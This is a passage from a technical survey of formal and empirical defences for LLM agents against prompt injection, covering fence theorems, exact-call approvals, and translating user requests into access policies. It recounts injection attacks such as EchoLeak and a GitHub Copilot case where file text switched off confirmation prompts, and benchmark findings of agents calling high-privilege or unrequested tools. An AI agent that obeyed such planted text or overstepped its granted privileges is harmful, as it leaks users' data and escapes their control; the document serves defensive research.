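The classical requirement for secrecy is noninterference, which means that nothing the attacker receives may depend on the user's secrets. Useful agents often violate it on purpose. For example, a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free. PlanTERS therefore compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content.

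A leak of two secrets σ₁ and σ₂ consists of two runs in which the attacker supplies the same text and receives different messages, depending on which secret the agent holds. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets,

the agent leaks (σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ the reference agent leaks (σ₁, σ₂)

The reference agent starts with the same memory and trusted inputs as the assistant, but the attacker may send it different text. If a planted instruction makes the assistant send the calendar, the attacker gains nothing, because an honest meeting request would have produced the same reply. If the instruction also makes the assistant send a password reset code, the assistant is insecure, because the reference agent never sends that code.

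The definition is too weak in some cases. Suppose the reference agent answers guesses about a secret with yes or no, and an injection makes the real agent send the whole secret. The attacker could already tell any two secrets apart by sending the reference agent a suitable guess, so the real agent counts as secure. Dongol gives a stricter version that rules this out, and the main theorem still holds for it.

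The theorem concerns a fence, a rule that withdraws tools once the agent reads untrusted content. In Dongol's example, a user asks an agent to summarise an email, which comes from an attacker. The agent first looks up the user's account number. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which the plan never uses. The email is meant to make the model fetch a page from the attacker's server and include the account number in the web address.

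| Step | Without a fence | With a fence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the account number | Fetching allowed | Fetching allowed |
| Agent reads the email | Fetching still allowed | Monitor revokes the fetch tool |
| Model obeys the email | Attacker receives the account number | Monitor denies the call |
| Agent writes the summary | Task complete | Task complete |

Without the fence, different account numbers produce different page requests. The reference agent requests no page, so the leak comes entirely from the injection and relative security fails. With the fence, the attacker receives nothing, whichever account number is used.

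The fence theorem generalises this to every plan and every choice of texts that the model might obey. It has the following conditions:

- At the first untrusted read, the monitor revokes every tool that an injection can call.
- No later input gives any of these tools back.
- Each injection that the model obeys leads to a single tool call, and the agent doesn't store the result.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, although the arguments of its calls may depend on the secrets.
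- The run is finite.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that reach it, but not their timing and not the monitor's refusals.

Under these conditions, the agent is relatively secure. For agents that run indefinitely, the theorem also requires that the model can't keep obeying injections forever. An agent that handles one request after another eventually needs its tools back, and the monitor may return them only in a fresh session, after the model has lost everything it retained from untrusted content.

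The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. Once untrusted text enters the model's context, the monitor denies every call that an injection can cause, and the denial changes neither the monitor's state nor what the attacker sees. The reference agent waits during such a call. In all other steps the two agents act identically, so the attacker receives the same messages from both.

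To rely on the theorem, a developer must also establish several facts about the software. A trusted interpreter must carry out the plan, and all calls and untrusted reads must go through the monitor one at a time. Text may reach the model only after the monitor has allowed the read. The attacker must not be able to write to trusted sources, so a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers can't count as trusted. A tool's reply must not depend on what the agent sends it, so the theorem doesn't cover a search engine that the attacker runs.

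The fixed schedule is the least realistic condition. A real model can react to a refusal, as Gemini CLI did when it switched to the shell after its file tool blocked a write. The fence would probably deny the second attempt too, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

The office agent has to send its email after it reads the vendor's report. A fence that revokes `send_email` at that point would make the task impossible. If the fence leaves `send_email` available and an injection can call it, the theorem does not apply. One alternative is to ask the user for approval, but Dongol shows that the result depends on exactly what the user approves.

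Suppose an agent reads an email, shows the user a reply, and sends it after the user agrees. If the approval covers the tool, it permits the next email whatever it contains. An injection that takes effect before the reply is sent can then email the user's private data to the attacker. That email also uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply the user approved.

If the approval covers the exact call, including its recipient and text, the monitor denies the injected email unless it is identical to the approved one. Dongol proves that this agent is relatively secure for every injection that tries to send something, provided that the model eventually stops obeying the injection. The agent still sends every approved reply and nothing else.

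The result fails for an attacker who can measure timing. If the private data equals the approved reply, the injected email goes out one step before the planned one would have, so the attacker learns that the data matches the reply. This leak hardly matters for most private data, because a match is unlikely.

*Agenra* also has approvals for exact calls and proves that each one works only once. These approvals are inconveniently strict, because an approval stops applying if the agent recomputes its summary, even when the text is identical.

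PlanTERS includes verdicts on 25 small agents, and some common defences do badly. For example, marking untrusted text and telling the model not to follow instructions in it fails whatever the marking, because the proof must cover a model that follows them anyway. Such markings may still help in practice, but only to the extent that the model ignores the marked instructions.

The proofs are about a mathematical description of agents and monitors that no finished product implements. They are about 31,600 lines of Isabelle, written with help from Claude Code, and Isabelle checked every proof. Any remaining mistake is therefore more likely to be in the definitions, which people had to compare with the paper by hand.

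### From leaks to unwanted actions

An agent can also harm its user without revealing anything, for example by paying the wrong person. A companion paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), extends the comparison to actions. An agent has relative integrity if an attacker can cause only sequences of actions that the reference agent could also produce from the same trusted inputs.

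Suppose a user asks an agent to "pay the invoice in Bob's latest email", and the attacker wrote the invoice. The agent violates integrity if it follows an instruction in the invoice to make a second payment to the attacker or to delete the email afterwards, because the reference agent would do neither. Following an instruction to replace the payee with the attacker does not violate integrity, because an ordinary invoice naming the attacker as payee would have had the same effect. The weakness in that case is in the plan, which lets whoever wrote the invoice decide who gets paid, and the definition is not meant to cover such weaknesses.

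Two published attacks show why secrecy and integrity need separate proofs. In EchoLeak, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put the user's data into the address of an image. Copilot normally includes images in its answers, so Dongol's model satisfies integrity but not secrecy. In CVE-2025-53773, text in a source file made GitHub Copilot switch off its confirmation prompts and run a command. The reported command revealed nothing, so that attack violated integrity but not secrecy.

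Even an agent with both secrecy and integrity can be vulnerable. Dongol used recordings from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts that should let a user in only with the right access code. One 18-character input got past 43 defences, which used 36 different codes. Dongol put an invented secret record behind each defence and found that both properties still held, because the reference agent could also reveal each record to someone who entered the right code, though not all of them in response to the same input. A third property, relative robustness, requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. This design fails that test, as it should. Comparing the codes in ordinary software instead of having the model do it fixes the problem.

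The fence theorem also holds for integrity and robustness, under the same conditions on the tools. Approval of exact calls also has all three properties if the model doesn't obey forever, but approval of a tool has none of them.

### Why a security proof needs separate evidence of utility

A monitor that blocks everything counts as secure by these definitions. Dongol writes, "A monitor that denies every call is trivially relatively secure". The comparison doesn't measure the lost usefulness, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't work either. In a banking task from AgentDojo, a fence stops the attacker's payment but also stops the user's bill from being paid. A list of approved payees lets the bill through, although an injection could then make the agent pay an approved company twice.

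Some tools check for this problem. One of Torlak's verified analyses determines whether a policy denies every request. *Agenra* includes a search of all sequences of calls up to a chosen length, which reports "vacuous" if it finds neither a violation nor a completed task. For the task of sending a report with approval, the verdict was "vacuous" at lengths four and five and "safe and useful" at six, the first length at which the agent could finish. At length eight, the search visited 12.3 million states and took two and a half minutes, so it suits only short tasks.

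Completing one task in a model is still weak evidence about real agents. *Agenra* also reports trials with two language models, Qwen and Hermes, on 20 attacked tasks each. Without a guard, Qwen sent the confidential report 15 times and Hermes sent it once. With Agenra, neither sent it. But with or without a guard, Qwen completed only 5 of its tasks and Hermes only 10, because the attacks distracted them from their work and a monitor can't make an agent write the right email.

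### What the proofs take as given

The table compares these three systems with Tether.

| Result | Property proved | Trusted parts | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Default deny, forbid over permit and five other properties of a Lean model | Lean, the parser, and the match between model and Rust program, which is only tested | Confirming users' identities, choosing the right policy |
| Agenra | Certified revisions preserve existing work; every allowed call has quota on both lists | Lean and its compiler, the Python code, the labels, the tools' declared effects | Inferring what the user meant, simultaneous calls |
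| PlanTERS | With a fence, an injection adds no leak and no action | The plan and its interpreter, complete mediation, the trusted inputs | Agents without a fixed plan, tools whose replies depend on the call, side channels |
| Tether | Added permissions never override a denial; seven guarantees for one policy | Linux, the tracer, the file layer, the proxy, the inference program, Lean and its compiler | Kernel exploits, sandbox escapes, harmful acts that break no data-flow rule |

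In every row, somebody has to supply the policy or the plan. The Cedar documentation states that "it is ultimately the user's responsibility to write policies correctly". *Agenra* does not cover "automatic intent inference and labeling of arbitrary content". Dongol's companion paper assumes that "the PLAN, the monitor and the user's inputs are trusted". Tether's guarantees and Torlak's analyses do concern the policy itself, but they compare it with another formal statement, and a person has to decide whether that statement expresses what the user wants.

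The proofs in *Agenra* were valid both before and after the researchers corrected a policy that allowed more than the user wanted. In the report task, the user wanted the agent to send Alice only the cleaned-up report, but the original policy let it send her any text labelled "Public". When the researchers replayed calls from their trials, the monitor accepted five emails whose text came from another source. They added a rule about where the text must come from, and the monitor then rejected all five and still allowed every legitimate way of doing the task.

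A correct policy can also become wrong later. The Cedar documentation describes a company where an employee called Alice leaves and a new Alice gets the same username. Any old policy that names `alice` then gives the new employee the old one's permissions, so the documentation recommends identifiers that nobody will reuse.

It also warns against programs that build a policy by inserting text into a half-finished rule. An attacker who controls the inserted text can turn a narrow permission into one that lets anyone do anything, and Cedar will enforce that policy correctly. Cedar offers templates that accept only a value in a fixed place, much as parameterised queries do for databases. This can keep an attacker from rewriting the rule, but someone still has to choose the right value.

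## Turning a request into a policy

When an agent acts for a user, the translator has to derive the policy from the user's request, and no proof about the monitor covers this step.

### When a translation is correct

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a criterion called mutual entailment. The request and the policy must agree on every authorization decision in every state the system can reach. Write N(s, a) for the decision the request implies about action a in state s, and P(s, a) for the policy's decision. The translation is correct if

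∀ reachable s, ∀ a: N(s, a) = P(s, a)

The state includes everything a decision could depend on, such as the files in the folder and the emails already sent. The criterion rules out policies that are too permissive or too restrictive.

Nobody can check this equation directly. A program can compute P(s, a) because the policy has exact semantics, but an ambiguous sentence doesn't determine N(s, a). A person or a model can judge what the user authorized in a particular state, but may be wrong, and another judge may disagree. Any automated test of whether P and N agree is therefore probabilistic.

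The paper splits the difficulty into three research problems:

- **Grounding** connects words to things in the system. Someone has to settle which addresses belong to "Alice" and what counts as "sensitive" before it makes sense to ask whether request and policy agree.
- **Checkability** is about restricting the form of requests and policies until a test of agreement becomes reliable. The test must be good enough that combining it with a deterministic monitor gives a meaningful guarantee.
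- **Synthesis** concerns the translator. It should come with a limit on how far its policy can differ from the request, and it should be able to revise the policy as the task changes, for example when the vendor's report turns out to have an annex.

### Three readings of one sentence

Here are three policies for "summarise the vendor report and send it to Alice." All three let the agent read the final report and send one email, and they differ only in which email:

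```
A  allow send_email when to == "alice@vendor.example"
                    and attachments == {}

B  allow send_email when to == "alice@vendor.example"
                    and attachments ⊆ {"report-final.pdf"}

C  allow send_email when to == "alice@company.example"
                    and attachments == {}
```

Policies A, B and C each follow from a fair reading of the request. Under Policy A, "it" means the summary. Under Policy B, the user may want Alice to have the report as well. Under Policy C, "Alice" means the Alice in purchasing.

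| Proposed email | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary to the vendor's Alice | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Summary to the vendor's Alice, report attached | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Summary to the Alice in purchasing | Deny | Deny | Allow |

The email with the attachment alone shows that A and B can't both match what the user meant. A cautious translator could choose A, which allows less, and accept that Alice may not get the figures. This approach fails for A and C because no email satisfies both, so a policy allowing only what both permit would stop the agent from sending anything.

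Grounding removes some of this ambiguity. If the address book lists only one Alice, at most one of A and C remains possible. But "it" is still ambiguous, whatever the address book contains.

### Asking a model for the whole policy

The simplest translator is a single call to a language model. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) describes Conseca, which gives a model the user's request, trusted context and the documentation of the agent's tools. The model returns a policy for this task. A deterministic program then checks each action against the policy and explains any denial, so the planner can propose another action or ask the user.

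Because the model reads only trusted material, an instruction hidden in the vendor's report can't affect the initial policy. For the office agent, the trusted context could include the address book, which helps with grounding. The weak point is the policy itself because, as Palumbo and colleagues point out, Conseca can enforce it deterministically, but there is no formal guarantee that it expresses what the user requires.

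Progent's model-written policies also start from the request, but they can change during the task. In the prompts that Shi and colleagues published, the model first decides whether the result of a tool call could require a policy update, and then writes the update. This would let the office agent open the annex. However, the model also reads text an attacker may have written, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that such text may lead it to relax the restrictions. Progent requires approval for any expansion, so whoever approves must catch the unsafe ones.

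Progent's low attack success rate on AgentDojo is only indirect evidence that the model writes good policies, because a policy can block every attack in a benchmark and still permit an email the user never wanted. Other benchmarks therefore compare inferred permissions with the correct ones.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that when language models translate text into temporal logic, more than 90% of their formulas have valid syntax, but the formulas often don't mean what the original text means. It lists translation with a proof of correctness as an open problem.

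Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested the single-call method by asking Claude to translate 372 access rules into Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine. Claude produced code for only 77 of them, and 57 of those translations, or 15.3% of all the rules, passed every automatic test.

Some of the mistakes were hard to notice because the code compiled without complaint. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe four kinds:

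- The policy denies by default but contains no active rule for a prohibition. If another rule permits the action, nothing overrides it.
- A condition such as "for their team" disappears.
- "The assigned nurse" becomes any nurse.
- The policy has no default, so the result for an unlisted request is undefined, and some systems treat that as permission.

All four can make a policy over-permissive.

### Having a model fill in a form

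Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's own system breaks the task into smaller steps:

1. A model extracts the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose from each statement.
2. A program compares these with the organization's lists of valid values, so that the model can't invent a department.
3. The model writes the Rego code, and a compiler and a style checker send errors back for up to three rounds of correction.
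4. Fixed checks look for phrases such as "their own" or "pending" and return the code if it lacks a matching condition.
5. The system generates tests from the extracted fields and runs them.

The longer process raised the share of policies that passed all tests from 15.3% with a single call to 50.3%. Most of the gain came from attempting more statements. For the 77 statements that both methods translated, 74.0% of the policies from the single call passed all tests, compared with 90.9% from the longer process.

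The system still rejected 166 statements because it found no clear subject, action or resource, even though the dataset's annotations listed all three. If the monitor denies by default, the only harm from rejecting a permission is that legitimate work gets blocked. Rejecting a prohibition is more dangerous, because a broader permission may then allow what the prohibition should have stopped.

The tests come from the same extracted fields as the code, so if the model misreads a sentence in the first step, the tests check for the wrong behaviour and the policy passes. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that their measure doesn't establish that a policy is equivalent to the original intent, and they plan to generate the tests separately.

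*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) uses the language model only to fill in a template that records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. A grammar blocks any output that doesn't fit the template. A compiler that doesn't use a language model then builds the policy, so the same completed template always produces the same policy. Every rule keeps a link to its source sentence.

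All outputs for 714 sentences from four public datasets compiled, compared with 95.5% when the researchers switched the grammar off. The researchers themselves judged that the rules matched the meaning of the sentence in 95.7% of cases. They did not know which of several systems had produced each output. Only 30–64% of outputs, depending on the dataset, exactly matched the reference translations, but many of the differences were harmless, such as a plural in place of a singular. Some sentences probably have no single right translation, since two human annotators had not always agreed even on what type of rule a sentence stated.

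Meaning can also be lost after the model has finished, even if its translation is correct. The format that Habib and colleagues export to can't express conditions, so the normal export keeps them only as comments. A rule that students may register before a deadline would become permission to register at any time. A stricter export leaves out conditional permissions, which would stop students from registering at all.

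Everyday requests are vaguer than written rules. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (Wessner, Meuser and colleagues, 2026) deals with help desk messages such as "I need access to our GitLab", where the right GitLab server depends on who is asking. Its model receives the message, the sender's identity and a database of the organization's users, roles, devices and services. It fills in a form with the user, the service, the permitted devices and the decision, plus an expiry date or time of day if needed. Ordinary software then works out the policy change, and the people responsible for the affected departments approve it.

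The benchmark has 50 scenarios, each worded in nine ways. An answer counts as correct only if the whole form matches the expected one. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, got 96.9% right in a small simulated university. It made no mistakes when the message contained the exact identifiers and scored 94.7% when the message only hinted at the request, as in "gitlab is not working".

Some models were less accurate when the database was large. Llama 3.3 scored 83.3% in the small network but less than 20% when the database covered 40 departments. Wessner and colleagues solved this by searching the database for the 26 to 28 most relevant entries of each type and giving the model only those and the entries they refer to. Llama's accuracy rose back above 80%, and the best result for any model was 98.7%. They chose the number of entries so that the search never missed a necessary one on this benchmark. It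 might miss some in a new organization, where accuracy could be somewhat lower.

These are strong results for grounding, but every request in the benchmark has exactly one possible answer, so they don't show whether a model detects ambiguous requests. A model that always picked the first Alice in the address book could do well.

### Compiling rule documents into guard code

A translator can turn a company's ordinary-language rules for refunds or bookings into formal statements before any agent starts work. Researchers call this kind of translation autoformalization. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) argues that language models have made it practical by reducing the manual work that used to limit formal methods.

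*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) compiles policy documents into guard code for each tool. The guard runs before the tool and blocks any call that breaks the rules. The paper tests this on an airline's customer-service rules and describes the results as encouraging but preliminary.

*interwhen* (2026) adds a proof that the checking program meets a formal specification. A model translates the written rules into the specification, then writes both the program and the proof in Lean. If the proof fails, the program may be wrong or the specification may be impossible to satisfy, and the model can try again. However, if the specification misstates a rule, Lean will accept a program with the same mistake.

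Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate an airline's rules into Datalog five times and installed each version in FORGE. They then tested each version on three customer-service tasks that the model had not used while writing the rules, running each task five times. On average, 89.3% of the runs succeeded, compared with 100% for a policy written by people. Two of the translations also reached 100%, but the worst reached only 66.7%. Three tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the results show that the same method can produce a good policy on one attempt and a poor one on another.

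Companies also sell tools that draft Cedar policies from plain-language descriptions. Amazon includes one in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Cedar's validator and solver-based analyses can find errors in some drafts, but the validator accepts an otherwise valid rule that names the wrong person named Alice.

### What the available checks can catch

Palumbo and colleagues require a translated policy to have coverage, meaning that every relevant requirement in the text has at least one rule, and faithfulness, meaning that every rule has a justification in the text. For example, a policy that omits the ban on attachments lacks coverage, and one that adds an unrequested ban on Monday emails lacks faithfulness.

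To check coverage, their pipeline numbers the requirements and makes each rule cite the one it implements. A program can then find requirements that no rule cites and rules that cite no requirement, but it can't check whether a rule correctly states the requirement it cites. For that, a model describes each rule in English before it is given the original text, which could bias the description, and then compares the description with that text.

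The pipeline also compares the rules with recordings of real runs. This catches rules that depend on a field the tools never return. Such a rule never applies and causes no error message. Finally, a model acting as a judge decides from the original text whether each recorded action was permitted. The pipeline revises the policy until its decisions match the judge's or someone establishes that the judge was wrong.

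All five translations passed these checks, yet 8 of the 75 test runs failed. Seven of the failures came from one task, in which the policy blocked a legitimate cancellation. Under the airline's rules, the reason for cancelling matters only when the customer relies on travel insurance, but the faulty translations required an accepted reason for every cancellation.

The recordings contained three attempts to cancel, and the judge labeled all three as violations. A rule that banned all cancellations would have matched those verdicts just as well. To catch an over-restrictive rule, the test cases must include actions that the rule should allow. The same model also served as both translator and judge, so a misreading shared by both roles would not have produced a disagreement.

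A solver can search everything a policy permits, not just recorded actions, and find contradictions, rules that never apply and permissions that the author didn't expect. If an analyst checks whether any permitted email has an attachment, the solver would return an example for policy B and report that none exists for policy A. It can't decide which answer the user wants, and someone has to think of the question first. An analyst could have found the error in the airline policy by asking whether it ever allows a cancellation without a stated reason, but people are most likely to think of that question when they already suspect the answer.

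Some checks make sense for every policy. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli (2025) built a prototype in which a model fills in a form and a compiler turns the form into firewall settings (*Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration*). Before compiling, a program rejects any rule that allows traffic from anywhere to anywhere, because hardly anyone wants such a rule. The prototype passed about 85% of its handmade test cases.

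General tests like this miss most errors of meaning. Habib and colleagues report that in an earlier system by some of the same researchers, five tests of a policy's structure caught only 9.2% of the errors the researchers had planted. One kind of error produced a well-formed policy that gave a user access to a patient's whole record when the sentence mentioned only the patient's identifier.

Comparing independent translations can catch some of these errors. If two translators return different policies in a suitable language, a solver can find an action that one policy allows and the other forbids. For A and B, that action is sending the email with the report attached. The difference may come from a mistake or from an ambiguity in the request. In either case, the system can ask the user a precise question, here whether Alice should get the report itself.

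*Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) uses a related idea to train a smaller model. It groups logically equivalent translations and uses the variation among them to select training examples.

Wessner and colleagues provide some evidence that different models make different mistakes. They ran two wordings of one help-desk scenario 100 times on each of two models. When the message named Vincent Parks and asked for access from his PC, GPT-4.1 was right 99% of the time and Qwen3.5 only 20%, usually because Qwen3.5 chose the wrong service. When the message said "our Lab Technician" and described the task indirectly, Qwen3.5 rose to 78% and GPT-4.1 fell to 38%, mostly because GPT-4.1 left out the restriction to his PC.

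If the models' errors were independent, both would be right in about 20% of runs with the first wording and 30% with the second. Comparing their translations would send most of the other runs to a person, which is safe but requires a lot of human review. Ordinary requests should cause fewer disagreements, because the researchers chose this scenario after at least one model kept failing on it. The comparison can't detect a mistake that both translators make, and shared mistakes are more likely if the translators are copies of one model.

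Translating the policy back into English has the best measured results of these checks. Habib and colleagues' system writes each rule as a sentence and asks a model whether the source states it. Together with five simple checks that need no model, this found 26 of the 31 errors and flagged 10.5% of the sentences, so a reviewer would read about 75 sentences instead of 714. The model is better at catching invented or distorted rules than missing ones, because a rule that the translator left out produces no sentence to check.

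The user who made the request can read the back-translation too, but this is useful only if the wording is exact. "The agent may email the summary to Alice" describes policies A and C equally well, and a user with one particular Alice in mind would accept either. The user is more likely to spot the error if the text gives the full address and states that the email has no attachments.

### Letting the translator only remove permissions

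None of these checks guarantees a correct policy. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, therefore limit the damage an incorrect one can do. The operator sets a fixed policy, which acts as a ceiling on everything the agent may ever do. For each request, a translator writes a short-lived certificate that lists the permitted kinds of action, the resources and limits such as a maximum amount. As with Progent's layered policies, a call needs permission from both. If S is the set of calls that the ceiling allows and P the set that the certificate allows, the agent can make only the calls in

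S ∩ P ⊆ S

The server applies this rule in four steps:

1. It derives the certificate from the user's authenticated message. Documents, tool results and the agent's memory can't serve as a source of authority.
2. It hides the tools that the certificate doesn't cover, so the model has fewer opportunities to choose a wrong one.
3. When the agent proposes a call, the server checks the ceiling, the certificate's validity, the arguments and the expected effect.
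4. It carries out low-risk calls. Risky or uncertain ones become drafts or wait for confirmation.

If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one they approve, the agent first gets a certificate for reading only. After the user picks a record, the agent gets a second certificate for deleting.

Suppose the ceiling lets the office agent email colleagues and approved vendor contacts, but never send the confidential price list. The worst outcomes then depend on how the translator fails:

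| The translator's certificate | Emails the agent may send |
|---|---|
| Vendor's Alice, no attachments, as the user meant | That email |
| The Alice in purchasing | An email to the wrong person |
| Everything, because an attacker controls the translator | Any email under the ceiling, but never the price list |
| Nothing | None |

Zhu and Wang give short proofs that no certificate, however wrong or manipulated, can make a forbidden tool visible or get a call past the ceiling. A third result is that the server never carries out a call immediately if its risk is too high, the translator's confidence is too low or the server can't bound the call's effect. The confidence score offers little protection against a manipulated translator, which could report a high score. The other two conditions matter more in that case, provided they rely on information the translator doesn't control.

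Keeping the agent within the user's request further requires that the certificate be at least as strict as the request and that the server not underestimate what a tool will do. The first assumption is the half of the agreement criterion that rules out over-permissive policies. If it fails, only the ceiling is still guaranteed to limit the agent. All these results also assume complete mediation and a correct ceiling.

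The ceiling is a crude answer to the synthesis problem. It ensures that any action the monitor wrongly allows lies within S, but it doesn't limit what the monitor wrongly blocks. Operators can also tighten the ceiling later. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that narrowing the permitted actions preserves earlier exclusions, as long as the policy's meaning and its enforcement stay the same.

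NLAC has no such ceiling, because its purpose is to grant new access. Instead, it limits mistakes by letting a translated request change the rules of at most two departments. Access requires permission from both, so the people responsible for those rules have to catch any mistakes.

In Zhu and Wang's tests, three open-weight models identified the right kind of action in 73–85% of requests, but the right resources in only 18–58%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the full system accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the request but carried out none of them. In 24 of the 40, the certificate's limits were missing or too loose, so a request to record an amount of 23.50 could result in a draft for 2,350.

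The absence of harmful actions is less impressive because the agents also completed none of the 108 harmless trials. In 36 of these they produced a draft for someone to review, and in 67 they made a malformed call. The ceiling and the certificates were not the main cause. In a separate test with scripted calls and correct certificates supplied by the researchers, 44 of 102 harmless tasks finished directly, the same number as without certificates.

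Zhu and Wang also rescored the recorded trials under stricter rules for missing limits. No unsafe drafts remained, but the number of useful drafts fell from 36 to 15. They wrote these rules after examining the failures, so the rules might do worse on new tasks.

A ceiling helps more when it closely fits the agent's ordinary work. An agent that only files expense claims can have a tight ceiling. A general office assistant needs permission to email both Alices, because some tasks involve one and some the other, so its ceiling can't stop an email to the wrong Alice.

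## How often inferred permissions miss what the user authorized

A ceiling limits the damage a wrong policy can do, but below it the user depends on the translator to choose the right permissions. Researchers test this by comparing a model's choices with a reference set of permissions that people have judged correct for a task.

### Scoring permissions

Let G be the set of permissions that a policy grants and R the reference set. The policy is over-permissive if G contains something that R doesn't, and over-restrictive if R contains something that G doesn't. Two ratios measure the size of the errors:

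precision = |G ∩ R| / |G|

recall = |G ∩ R| / |R|

Low precision means that the policy grants too much, and low recall means that it grants too little.

Suppose the office agent needs four permissions: to search the files, read the final report, look up Alice and email the vendor's Alice. If the translator picks the Alice in purchasing instead, G also has four permissions, but only three of them are in R. Precision and recall are both 75%, so the policy is both over-permissive and over-restrictive. Comparing only the number of permissions would not reveal either error.

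Both ratios treat all permissions alike, although permission to email an outsider is usually more dangerous than permission to read a public file. Papers also differ in what they report. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria and recommends measuring false denials and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

### Who writes the reference set

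For *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 720 requests to agents in eight domains with private data, such as banking and healthcare. Each request's reference set is the smallest set of tools needed to do what the user literally asked. For "check my balance", it contains only the tool that returns the checking account balance.

Two trained annotators independently labeled the first 240 requests. Their agreement was 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They disagreed on 22 requests. Fourteen of these disagreements concerned how far a moderately specific request extends, for example whether it covers related metadata. Five concerned requests that might call for several operations, and three concerned steps that the task requires but the user didn't mention. The researchers settled all 22 in favor of the smaller set.

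Agreement this high shows that people can apply the literal rule consistently, but it doesn't show that users mean their words literally. The researchers expanded 240 requests to 720 by rewording them to be more or less specific, and every version of a request kept the same reference set. As a result, "Give me an update on my finances" authorizes only a look at the checking account, and an agent that also retrieves the savings balance exceeds its authorization.

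Zhang and colleagues checked this by asking people to imagine they had made the request and to rate 340 of the agents' extra calls:

| Request | Unwanted | Neutral | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 93.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Moderately specific | 79.0% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| Vague | 63.9% | 20.5% | 15.6% |

The literal rule therefore works well for precise requests but overstates errors for vague ones. Even these ratings are guesses about intent, because no real user made the requests.

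The benchmark in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) instead expects the monitor to block the call if the request leaves a detail for the agent to look up and the agent hasn't resolved it before submitting the task. An agent that reads vague requests narrowly could do well on OverAct and still fail this test.

### Models that write permissions

The most direct test of a translator is AuthBench, from *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026). *Beyond OAuth* has an unrelated benchmark of the same name. AuthBench has 120 realistic tasks for a command-line agent. Before each task, a model receives the instruction and the environment and writes a policy listing which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the reference permissions. Programs also check whether an agent can complete the task under the policy and whether an attack succeeds,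 which helps distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones.

Leading models often left out a permission that a later step needed and, in the same policy, granted access that the task never used or that exposed sensitive files. Telling such a model to be stricter or more generous would reduce one error and probably increase the other. Longer reasoning didn't help either. It led some models to write broad policies that exposed files more consistently, and others to write tight policies that broke the task more consistently.

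Yan and colleagues argue that finding everything the task needs while rejecting everything else is too much for the model to do at once, so they split the work into two passes. The model first simulates the task step by step and grants whatever each step seems to require. It then checks whether the task justifies each entry and how sensitive that entry is. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to write tight policies and lowered the attack success rate for every model tested.

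Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit from a separate removal step when agents plan their own tool calls. On moderate and vague requests, the agents called 2.28 times as many tools as the reference set contained. Asking them to justify each planned call raised the ratio to 2.42, because they treated a plausible reason as permission. When they also had to remove the calls they couldn't justify, the ratio fell to 1.68, but the share of required tools they called also fell, from 94% to 89%.

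A tight policy doesn't have to make an agent less useful. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a model to write permissions for subagents, which handle parts of a larger task. In one example, several subagents had to judge whether a reported change to a boundary was justified. The untrained model let the legal subagent search and read a whole folder of documents, while the trained model let it read one file. The subagents completed all five rounds with the trained model's permissions and four of five with the untrained model's. This is a single example, chosen by the researchers, but it shows that precise permissions are possible when the task is clear.

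### Agents that choose tools

Other benchmarks test what an agent does with permissions it already has. In OverAct's main test, the agent may call any of six tools, and the score depends on which ones it calls. The ratio of tool calls made to tools required ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and the seven models made about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request. DeepSeek-v3 also failed to call a fifth of the required tools, so its low ratio doesn't really show restraint.

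*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents use more privilege than a task needs. Each of the 544 scenarios in its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has three ordinary and three high-privilege tools, any of which can complete the task. To change one employee's manager, for instance, the agent can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the company's database, which skips the usual checks. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error. The agent makes a mistake if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

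*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the test on eight models. It also counted every use of a high-privilege tool, including uses after the agent had tried each ordinary tool once. Those uses are still unnecessary because the ordinary tools work on the second attempt. The table gives the share of scenarios for the seven models tested in both studies.

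| Model | Too early, Yang and colleagues | Too early, Parkinson and colleagues | At any point, Parkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
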